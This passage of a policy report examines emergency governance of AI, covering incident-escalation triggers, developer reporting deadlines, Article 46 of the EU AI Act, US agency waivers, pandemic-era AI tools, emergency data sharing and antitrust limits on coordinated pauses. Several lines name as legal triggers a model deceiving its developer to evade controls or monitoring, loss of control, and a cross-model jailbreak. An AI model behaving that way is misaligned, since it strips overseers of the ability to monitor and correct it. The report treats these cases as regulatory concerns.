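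1. **AI's role.** Was an AI system part of the cause? Assessors record how confident they are, and keep a doubtful case open while they look for more evidence.
2. **Scope.** Some laws leave out areas such as defence. The framework excludes none.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Assessors escalate at once if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They do the same if someone has taken the weights of a model that would be seriously dangerous without its safeguards and nobody has confirmed containment, or if a developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.
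4. **Patterns.** Assessors combine the harm from incidents with a shared root cause. They look for related incidents within about 30 days if the cause is technical, such as a common model or dataset. The window is 60 days for a shared way of using AI, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models.
5. **Severity.** Assessors rate the harm from 1 to 5 in each of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy. Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any one category means escalation.
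6. **Spread.** Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if containing it requires action abroad or if the harm is irreversible. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
7. **Permanent damage.** Assessors escalate a contained incident if it did irreversible harm with consequences for other countries.
8. **Near misses.** An event that almost caused level 4 or 5 harm leads to an alert if the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

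The immediate triggers address a gap between what developers and governments can see. A developer may know that thieves copied its weights but have no way to learn what they did next. Police may find the victims of an attack without knowing which model the attackers used. If the rule requires proof of harm, neither can provide it until late. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour mandatory reporting, since the developer usually sees the danger first and has the least incentive to report it.

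The assessors tried the framework on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, including a state-backed group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against several countries and the mass production of sexualised images with the Grok chatbot, which reached roughly 6,700 images an hour. Two led to alerts, including one over an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, that revealed about 1.5 million login tokens. The assessors discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

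The trials also exposed some unresolved problems. The assessors discarded a case about military targeting as out of scope, even though the framework doesn't exclude any field. Level 4 means serious and potentially lasting harm, which two governments could easily judge differently. The test for patterns is even harder to apply, because most of it requires data from several developers. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases can't represent every kind of risk and that other assessors might reach different results.

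Under the framework, assessors who don't know whether harm is reversible should assume the worst case that fits the evidence and revise it later. The reasoning comes from environmental economics. A government that avoids irreversible damage can still change its mind once it knows more. This is sensible when the result is a call between governments, which does little harm. But under the decision rule, a worst-case H makes almost any action look worthwhile, so it would be dangerous to use the same assumption as a trigger for shutting models down.

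### What developers must report, and how soon

Governments can't apply any of these triggers unless someone tells them about the event. The reporting laws differ mainly in whether harm must occur before a developer has to report.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
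- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

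Only the deception category applies without actual harm. Legislators narrowed some of the others to meet opponents' concerns, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer need not report the theft unless death, injury or a catastrophe follows. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger does not change this, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

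Developers that sign the EU Code must give earlier warning. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights. For a disruption, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused it is enough to require a report (ALLAI, 2025). After the first report, the developer must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

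| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
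| EU Code | Other serious incidents | Up to 15 days |

The Code handles near misses less well. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Code has no separate channel for reporting them. A developer can wait to report them until a four-weekly update or the final report on another incident that did cause harm. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect reports of near misses because the same fault may cause a crash next time.

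Neither the AI Act's definition of a serious incident nor SB 53 counts smaller incidents together, so a hundred separate cases of a chatbot encouraging delusions might never reach the threshold if each is judged alone. California lets the public file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which could help officials notice a pattern. But Johnson (2025) reported that the state's annual summaries, due from 2027, will not name the models involved.

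### China's emergency framework

China has placed AI within its general system for disasters. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as subjects for monitoring and prevention. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain how this fits with the country's Emergency Response Law, which divides the work into four phases:

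1. prevention and preparedness;
2. monitoring and early warning;
3. response and rescue;
4. recovery and reconstruction.

In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued guidance that applies these phases to generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The levels give officials more options than the WHO's original alarm did. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's current AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped.

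They propose adding capability triggers to the two early phases. Developers would test for dangerous abilities at set intervals and commit in advance to what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI already works roughly this way. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release.

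One red line covers models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Search engines and textbooks arguably do that too, so developers need a measure of how much help is too much. The framework therefore pairs its red lines with benchmarks, which makes them easier to test but also gives them the usual weaknesses of capability tests.

### Who should decide

The developer can act fastest because it has the logs, understands the model and can cut off access without waiting for a government order. It is therefore well placed to take the first protective step. But because it loses money and reputation by admitting a problem, it is a poor choice to decide alone whether an incident is serious enough to report, or when the danger is over.

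A regulator can keep specialist staff and compare reports from several companies, which no single developer can do. In the EU, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, gain access to general-purpose models and order recalls, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A regulator still depends on companies for much of its evidence. It may also hesitate, as the WHO did, if officials expect more blame for a false alarm than for a delay.

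An expert panel can judge technical evidence better than most politicians, and a minister who ignores its published advice has to explain why. But experts often disagree. In July 2022 the WHO's mpox committee could not reach a consensus, and the director-general declared an emergency anyway. Experts also have no special authority to decide how much economic damage is acceptable. Members of an AI panel would need to be chosen and cleared to see secret evidence before an emergency. Chatham House recommends using existing channels between technical experts and policymakers.

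Ministers can see intelligence that a regulator may not, and voters can hold them responsible for how they weigh safety against other interests. That makes them suitable for the most disruptive decisions, such as stopping a model that hospitals and banks rely on. But ministers are also the most likely to act for political reasons. A minister might protect a favoured domestic company from a justified order, or use an emergency against a company that has criticised the government.

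A court is more independent, but it can't monitor incidents and normally waits for somebody to bring a case. Judges can grant an urgent order within hours, though they may hear only the government's side and have little time to question the technical evidence. They are better placed to decide a few days later whether the order should continue, after the developer has had a chance to respond. By then the government should also be able to present evidence beyond the initial warning.

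## Using an AI system before its checks are complete

The most common exception that relaxes a rule lets people use a product before its checks are finished. Medical regulators have the most experience with this. In 2020 the US drug regulator authorised hundreds of unapproved tests, treatments and vaccines, with very mixed results. The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception, and US federal agencies can waive safety checks on the AI they use. The main worry in these cases is that the product won't work. Giving security teams early access to a restricted model raises a different worry, that the model will help people who shouldn't have access to it.

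### Emergency Use Authorization

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only after its maker has shown that it works. An Emergency Use Authorization lets the agency permit an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, on weaker evidence. Two officials have to act, as FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) explains. The health secretary first declares that circumstances justify emergency use, based on a finding of an actual or potential emergency involving a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, which includes new infectious diseases. The FDA's commissioner then decides on each product separately, and may authorise it only if four conditions hold:

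- the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
- it is reasonable to believe, on all the available evidence, that the product "may be effective";
- its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The second condition is the lower standard of proof. The fourth stops a company from using an emergency to bypass the normal process when doctors already have something that works. An approved product counts as unavailable if supplies can't meet the need, and as inadequate if, for example, it comes only as a tablet and some patients can't swallow tablets. For an AI tool, the alternative would often be the staff who did the job before, so a hospital would have to explain why its nurses could not keep sorting patients themselves.

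As far as the emergency allows, the FDA must also tell doctors and patients that the product has only an emergency authorisation, which benefits and risks are known, how much remains uncertain, and what the alternatives are. Patients must also be told that they can refuse. This works well for a pill but less well for software that ranks patients for scarce beds, because a patient who refuses still needs a place in the queue.

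The health secretary's declaration has no fixed end date and lasts until the secretary finds that the circumstances behind it have ended, or until the FDA approves the product for the same use. The FDA can revoke an individual authorisation sooner if the product no longer meets the conditions or if public safety requires it.

The process can also start before anyone is ill. The FDA encourages developers to submit data in advance, and the health secretary can act when there is a significant potential for an emergency. The secretary made such a finding in August 2025 about New World screwworm, a flesh-eating parasite, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*. The power also covers medical devices, and the FDA has already used it for AI. In March 2021 it authorised an armband from Tiger Tech whose machine-learning software looked for signs of abnormal blood clotting that might indicate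 Covid.

### Hydroxychloroquine and the vaccines

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for Covid patients in hospital. President Trump had praised them at a press briefing nine days earlier. The FDA (2020) listed the evidence it had used in the memo that explains its later reversal. Laboratory tests suggested the drugs could act against the virus. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement, but didn't specify the comparison group. In a French survey of 20 patients, the amount of virus fell over six days, compared with a group the researchers had not chosen at random.

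The FDA limited the authorisation to patients who could not join a clinical trial. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely for Covid, which made them harder to get for trials and for patients who took them for approved uses. This also gave the FDA a practical reason to act, since the authorisation released supplies from the national stockpile.

The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days. By then a randomised trial of 150 patients had found that hydroxychloroquine didn't clear the virus any faster. A much larger British trial, RECOVERY, had compared 1,542 patients on the drug with 3,132 who received usual care. It showed no sign of a benefit: 25.7% of patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those receiving usual care. The FDA was also still receiving reports of serious heart problems.

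The FDA's pharmacologists later re-examined the laboratory studies and found that researchers had compared the wrong drug concentrations. The recommended doses were unlikely to stop the virus, and doses high enough to do so would have been too toxic. The lower standard of proof allowed the FDA to act on thin evidence, but a more careful reading of that evidence in March might have prevented the authorisation.

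The reversal was also slow. BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* reports that the revocation came more than six weeks after the FDA first raised safety concerns, and that critics had accused the agency of giving in to the president over the original decision.

The FDA published its requirements for COVID-19 vaccines before it saw the trial results. In June 2020 it announced that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases. On 6 October it added that trials should have followed at least half of their participants for at least two months after the last dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. This second requirement made authorisation before the November election practically impossible, and the White House had reportedly resisted it.

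Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had about 43,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. There were 8 Covid cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, a reduction of 95%. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December 2020 and gave it full approval in August 2021.

Two months of observation could not reveal every side effect. In April 2021 US health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after doctors reported six cases of a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot among nearly seven million recipients. Even a trial of 40,000 people would almost certainly miss a side effect that rare. The agencies found it because they kept collecting reports after the authorisation.

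Demanding more evidence was easier to justify for the vaccines, which went to healthy people, than for hydroxychloroquine in March, when doctors were watching patients die with no proven treatment. But RECOVERY had begun enrolling patients before the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, and in about eleven weeks it settled whether the drug worked. Publishing a threshold in advance also gave the regulator a standard to cite when politicians wanted a quicker answer. A government that expects to need AI in emergencies could also publish thresholds in advance, such as the error rate it would tolerate in a tool that ranks emergency calls.

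### Article 46 of the AI Act

Article 46 is a derogation from the conformity assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure* reproduces its seven paragraphs, which work as follows:

1. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, may authorise a specific high-risk system before its assessment is complete. It needs a justified request and exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation covers only that country, for a limited period while the assessment continues.
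2. Police and civil protection agencies may start using a system without authorisation in an urgent situation. There must be exceptional reasons of public security, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety. They have to request authorisation during the use or promptly afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results and outputs.
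3. The authority may grant an authorisation only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. It must inform the Commission and the other member states, though it may leave out sensitive operational data from law enforcement.
4. The Commission and the other member states have 15 calendar days to object to an authorisation under the first paragraph. If nobody does, the law treats it as justified.
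5. If a member state objects, or the Commission believes the authorisation breaks EU law, the Commission consults the country concerned and gives the companies involved a chance to respond. The Commission then decides.
6. If the Commission finds the authorisation unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it.
7. High-risk systems in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, can use only the derogations in those laws.

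Under its third paragraph, Article 46 postpones the assessment procedure but leaves the substantive requirements in force. The system still needs risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. The American rule for medical products is very different, because it lets the FDA accept weaker proof that a product works.

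The authority has to conclude that the system complies before anyone has finished the procedure that normally shows compliance. Presumably it can rely on a quicker review of documents and test results, but the article doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. A strict authority could make the exception useless in a two-day emergency, and a lax one could approve a system based on documents it has barely read.

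The exception may be harder to satisfy than the ordinary rule. Developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and only some biometric systems need an outside body. A developer that relies on Article 46 therefore replaces its own check with a decision by a public authority. The exception saves the most time when the developer's paperwork is unfinished or an outside assessor has a long queue.

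Nobody needs the derogation yet, because the postponed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start only in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start even later. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their supervisory and assessment arrangements. That slowness also matters in emergencies, because an exception that depends on a national authority is of little use if the authority has no staff who can judge an AI system at short notice.

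### A flood in 2028

Suppose a river bursts its banks in an EU country in January 2028. A civil protection agency wants to use a tool that transcribes emergency calls and ranks the callers' addresses for rescue boats. The EU AI Act classes systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services as high-risk, and the developer expects its assessment to take another three months.

On day 1, 400 households are calling for help and the agency has 20 boats. This is a specific and imminent threat to life, so the agency can start using the system immediately under the second paragraph. It applies for authorisation the next day. A hospital couldn't use this route, because only law enforcement and civil protection authorities may start before applying for authorisation.

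On day 10 the authority finishes its review. It has found that the tool often mistranscribes calls in a minority language and so ranks the callers' households too low. The developer changes the tool to send such calls to a human operator. The authority concludes that the tool now meets the requirements, authorises it, and informs the Commission and the other member states the same day. They have until day 25 to object.

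If the authority had refused, the agency would have had to stop on day 10 and discard every ranking. Discarding the output makes sense for police, who might otherwise keep building cases on a system they should not have used. It does little in a rescue, where the boats have already gone out, and losing the rankings could make it harder to find out whether anyone was left behind because of them. Article 46 has no express exception for keeping a copy for investigators.

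By day 40 nobody has objected and the water has gone down, but the assessment still isn't finished. The agency wants to keep the tool for ordinary emergency calls. The article ties the authorisation's length to the assessment as well as to the exceptional reasons, and sets no maximum number of days. If the authority wrote only "until the assessment is complete", the agency could argue that it may keep using the tool for another two months after the flood. The authority could have prevented this on day 10 by limiting the authorisation to flood rescue and setting it to expire when the flood warning ended.

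Even if a neighbouring country had objected on day 20, the tool could still have been running on day 40. The Commission would have had to start consultations without delay, but Article 46 sets no deadline for its decision and does not suspend the authorisation in the meantime.

### Waivers for US federal agencies

US agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026). The agencies classed 12% of these uses as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. These figures leave out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

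*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its effects, have somebody independent review that assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, keep it under human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

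An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these requirements for a specific system after consulting other relevant officials. After a risk assessment of that system, the officer must conclude in writing that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An emergency could satisfy either ground, but neither requires one, so the waiver is broader than an emergency exception.

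The officer can't delegate the decision and must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid, though the memo doesn't limit how many times the officer can do so. Under the same memo, the officer is also expected to promote the agency's AI goals, which makes the officer an awkward choice to decide when safety checks are an obstacle.

The reporting rules are better. Agencies must tell OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, and must publish a summary with the reasons. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set 3 April 2026 as the deadline for the first public summaries. If an agency keeps a use secret, it must still publish how many such uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

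Agencies seem to have granted very few waivers. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the April deadline, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes only one waiver in use. The Energy Department had waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the review wasn't required because the department didn't class the tool as high-impact. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

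Extra time was more common under the previous administration's rules. OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). At about the same time, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 227 uses that affected rights or safety, so the extensions may have covered most of them.

Agencies had easier ways to avoid the checks than a waiver, so the low number of waivers in 2026 doesn't mean that they completed the checks. An agency can decide that a use it first presumed to be high-impact is not, as agencies did for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory. Around the deadline, the Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant this way.

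An agency can also call a system a pilot, which exempts it from the minimum practices if the programme is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used a licence-plate tool since September 2025, but by July 2026 had relabelled it as a pilot and removed the entries about its safeguards. The agency did not explain the new label, whereas a waiver would have required a written reason.

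Some agencies used systems before completing the checks. FedScoop found that in January 2026 the same agency was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs of their faces, while the app's impact assessment was unfinished.

It is hard to measure how widespread this is. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 data and finds that agencies left each question about safeguards blank for about 71% of them. Only 16 systems had an established way to appeal. But OMB requires these answers only for fully deployed systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445, and its updated inventory in April listed 90 as deployed. Many of the blanks may therefore concern systems not yet in use.

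The Department of Homeland Security went further in September 2026 with a directive that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). One prohibition bars the department from using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. Critics objected that a waiver needs no independent review or notice to Congress and has no expiry date.

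A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's annual confirmation and reporting duties should still apply when the officer waives an OMB safeguard. They might not apply when the officer waives a prohibition that the department wrote. An earlier department rule on face recognition was much closer to a proper emergency exception. According to HSToday, it allowed provisional approval in "exigent circumstances" and required the department to start the normal compliance work within 30 days.

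### AI tools in the pandemic

Covid gave researchers a reason to build AI tools quickly, and they published hundreds of models to diagnose the disease, read chest scans, or predict which patients would die. Two groups of reviewers then checked how good the models were.

Wynants and colleagues began their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, in the first months of the pandemic and kept updating it. They searched for studies that presented or tested a prediction model and used a standard checklist to judge each one's risk of bias, the risk that design flaws made the model look more accurate than it was. Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, looked only at models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020,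 kept 415 after a first screening, and examined in detail the 62 that passed a quality check of their methods and documentation.

| Review | What the reviewers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wynants and colleagues, April 2020 | 31 models | All at high risk of bias |
| Wynants and colleagues, early 2021 | 232 models | All at high or unclear risk of bias; two looked promising |
| Roberts and colleagues, 2021 | 62 imaging studies | No model was ready for clinical use |
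| Wynants and colleagues, 2022 | 606 new models or new tests of existing ones, nearly all predicting how patients would fare | 29 at low risk of bias, 32 unclear, 545 high |

Many of the flaws were basic. In the 2022 update, two-thirds of the 606 entries had too few patients. Roberts and colleagues found that several teams had used scans of children aged one to five as their images of patients without Covid, while their Covid patients were adults. A model trained on such data can score very well by telling adults from children. Other teams combined public collections that shared some images, so they might unknowingly have tested a model on images it had been trained on.

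These results are strong evidence against authorising a tool on the basis of high accuracy reported by its developers. They are weaker evidence about what happens when hospitals use AI early, because the reviewers assessed published studies and did not follow patients, and most of the models were probably never used in hospitals. We therefore can't tell from them how many people the tools harmed, or whether the few tools that hospitals did use were better than the rest.

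The reviews also don't show that speed itself was the problem. More time would not have helped a team that used children's scans for comparison, but a competent reviewer could have spotted the mistake in an afternoon. The 4C Mortality Score, one of the two promising models in the 2021 update, was also developed quickly. Its developers used records from 35,463 patients admitted to British hospitals between February and May 2020, tested the score on another 22,361, and published it that September. They could move this quickly because, years before the pandemic, a research network had prepared a common protocol for collecting patient data.

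Later studies tested some models at new hospitals. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave et al., 2021) found that systems that seemed accurate on X-rays from familiar hospitals failed on X-rays from others. The systems had relied on incidental features, such as text markers and the patient's position, more than on signs of disease.

Singh and colleagues (2021) studied the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates how likely a patient is to get much worse. More than 100 US hospitals already had it, and many relied on it for Covid patients before anyone had independently tested it on those patients. Among 392 Covid admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital, the index ranked a patient who later deteriorated above one who did not about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was useful, but far from reliable enough to decide alone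 who needed intensive care. The test required only the hospital's own records and a few months of patients, so an authority that permits early use could reasonably require such a test from the first day.

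## Sharing data in an emergency

Researchers at the University of Michigan could test the Epic index because their own hospital held the patient records. In many emergencies, the people who need information have to get it from someone else, and three kinds of law can restrict sharing. Privacy law protects the people the data describes, trade secret law protects the company that holds the data, and competition law protects customers from rivals who cooperate too closely. An exception to one of these laws doesn't suspend the others, so a developer might be allowed to give a government its safety test results and still risk a lawsuit for agreeing with a competitor on how to respond to them.

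### Health records

US health privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law, already let hospitals share records for treatment, report diseases to health authorities, and warn people about serious and imminent threats, so the emergency waiver can be very narrow. It requires declarations from both the president and the health secretary. The secretary may then suspend penalties for hospitals that break a few specific rules. For example, a hospital may talk to a patient's relatives without first getting the patient's agreement, and need not hand out its privacy notice.

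The waiver covers only hospitals in the emergency area that have activated a disaster plan, and it lasts at most 72 hours from each hospital's activation. The health secretary granted it for Covid from 15 March 2020. A hospital that activated its plan that day had to follow the normal rules again on 18 March, early in the pandemic.

For longer needs, the health department relied on an informal promise. On 17 March it announced that it would not penalise doctors who, in good faith, treated patients over ordinary video apps that fell short of the privacy rules. The promise had no fixed end date and lasted until May 2023, with another 90 days for doctors to switch to compliant software. Doctors needed video calls for much longer than three days, and if a formal exception is too short for the emergency, officials will probably look for a looser way to get the same result.

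England went further and made sharing compulsory. Regulations from 2002 let the health secretary order organisations to use confidential patient information to control infectious disease. In March 2020 the secretary sent notices ordering health service bodies, family doctors and local authorities to do this for Covid. The notices set aside the duty of confidentiality for that purpose, but data protection law still applied.

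Researchers used this access to build OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing family doctors' records without moving them from the computers where they were stored. Within months they had examined the records of more than 17 million adults, including nearly 11,000 who died of Covid, and estimated how age, diabetes and other factors changed the risk of dying.

The notices were due to expire on 30 September 2020. Ministers extended them four times, and they lapsed on 30 June 2022, after 27 months. Organisations that wanted to keep using the data then needed another legal basis. The early extensions are easy to defend, since England's deadliest wave came in the winter of 2020–21. Ministers had to reconsider the notices before each expiry date, but nobody else had a say, because the office that issued the notices also decided whether to renew them.

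### TraceTogether

Singapore's contact-tracing programme, TraceTogether, shows how data collected for an emergency can be used for another purpose. From March 2020, phones running its app exchanged Bluetooth signals with nearby phones and recorded the contact. People who tested positive uploaded their records so that health officials could find whoever they had met. Ministers promised that officials would use the data only for contact tracing, and by January 2021 nearly 80% of residents had the app or a small device that did the same job.

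That month a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets officers demand information for criminal investigations. The police had already done so in a murder case. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, admitted that he had not thought of the code when he made his promise. The promise had no legal force, so the police could use their existing powers to obtain the data despite it.

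Parliament responded in February 2021 with a law that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison, and the government had to delete it after the pandemic. In February 2023 the government announced that it had done so, except for records from the murder case. The new law was much narrower than the criminal code, but it still let police use the data, which ministers had said would not happen.

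Australia had already dealt with this problem in May 2020, when its parliament made it a crime to use data from the national tracing app for almost anything except contact tracing. This kept police from using the data from the start. A government that collects data for an emergency should therefore check which existing laws would allow other uses of the data, and pass a law blocking those uses before asking people to take part.

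### Chapter V of the EU Data Act

Early in the pandemic, the European Commission asked mobile phone operators for aggregated location data to study how people's movements spread the virus. The operators cooperated, and the Commission's researchers received data covering 22 EU countries and Norway. They could do this only because the companies were willing. Chapter V of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives public bodies a right to demand data from companies. It works in six steps:

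1. **Exceptional need.** The public body must need the data to respond to a public emergency and be unable to get it in time by other means under equivalent conditions. The emergency can be a disease outbreak, a natural disaster or a major human-caused disaster, including a cyberattack, but somebody must have officially determined or declared it. Outside an emergency, a body can ask only for non-personal data that it needs for a specific task set by law, and only after exhausting its other options.
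2. **Who may ask.** National public bodies, the Commission, the European Central Bank and other EU bodies may ask. They can't use the chapter to investigate or prosecute offences, or for customs and tax work.
3. **What they may ask for.** The request must identify the data, explain why the body needs it and for how long, and be proportionate. The body should ask for personal data only if other data won't do. The company must then anonymise it where possible, or otherwise replace names and similar identifiers with codes.
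4. **Deadlines.** The company must supply the data without undue delay. It has five working days to refuse or ask for changes in an emergency, and 30 in other cases. It may refuse if it doesn't control the data, if another body has already asked for the same data for the same purpose, or if the request breaks the rules.
5. **Payment.** Companies supply emergency data free of charge, though small firms can claim compensation. In other cases companies can generally recover their costs plus a reasonable margin.
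6. **Use and deletion.** The body may use the data only for compatible purposes and must delete it when it is no longer necessary. It may pass the data to non-profit researchers for related work, and they can keep it for up to six months after the body deletes its own copy.

A company cannot refuse to share data solely because the data contains trade secrets. It has to identify the secrets, and the public body must put protections in place, such as a confidentiality agreement, before it receives them.

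Chapter V covers private-sector data in general, so it could probably apply to an AI developer's usage logs and test results. Suppose attackers use a model to shut down hospital computers across a country, and the government declares an emergency. The health ministry might ask the developer which kinds of equipment the attackers asked the model about, so that other hospitals could disconnect theirs. It might also ask for the results of earlier tests of how well the model attacks such equipment.

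The ministry would face several obstacles. Chat logs are full of personal details that are hard to remove, because people describe themselves and others in their own words. The chapter covers only data a company already holds, so the ministry couldn't order a new test. The EU's AI Office can already demand information from developers of general-purpose models, so the ministry might struggle to show that it had no other way to get the data. It is also unclear how well the chapter would work against a developer that keeps all its relevant records in the United States.

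Timing is the biggest weakness. The emergency route opens only after a declaration, so officials can't use it to find out whether an emergency is coming. The five working days allowed for objections are also a long time in a cyberattack, which might last only two days. The chapter suits a long crisis, such as a pandemic or the recovery from an attack, much better than the first hours of an AI incident.

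### Why rival laboratories hesitate

Competition law creates a different problem, because the companies may want to cooperate. If one developer discovers that a jailbreak works on every major model, it can warn the others with little legal risk. The risk grows if the companies agree not to release new models until everyone has fixed the flaw.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are the standard example, and a joint pause looks a lot like one. Companies that lose can owe three times the damage they caused.

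The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and others then stop work on similar models. If each developer makes its own decision, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract, a court might rule it illegal automatically. If each developer contracts separately with a shared auditor, the risk is somewhere in between.

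A developer will hesitate to stop unless it knows its rivals have stopped too, so a useful pause needs commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. But these would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

A safety justification may not hold up in court. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a closely monitored pause aimed at preventing a catastrophe, since most of the potential victims are not the companies' customers. But a company would have to go through years of litigation to find out.

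### The request for a waiver

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the problem publicly on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he suggested that the government need not join the discussions but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

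OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption or legislation. The two positions are compatible, because developers can test their own models, admit outside evaluators and publish the results without an exemption, but may well need one before agreeing with each other to train models more slowly.

The public exchange was enough to prompt a lawsuit. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal deal by publicly agreeing with Amodei's proposals on the day the essay appeared, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust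 exemption.

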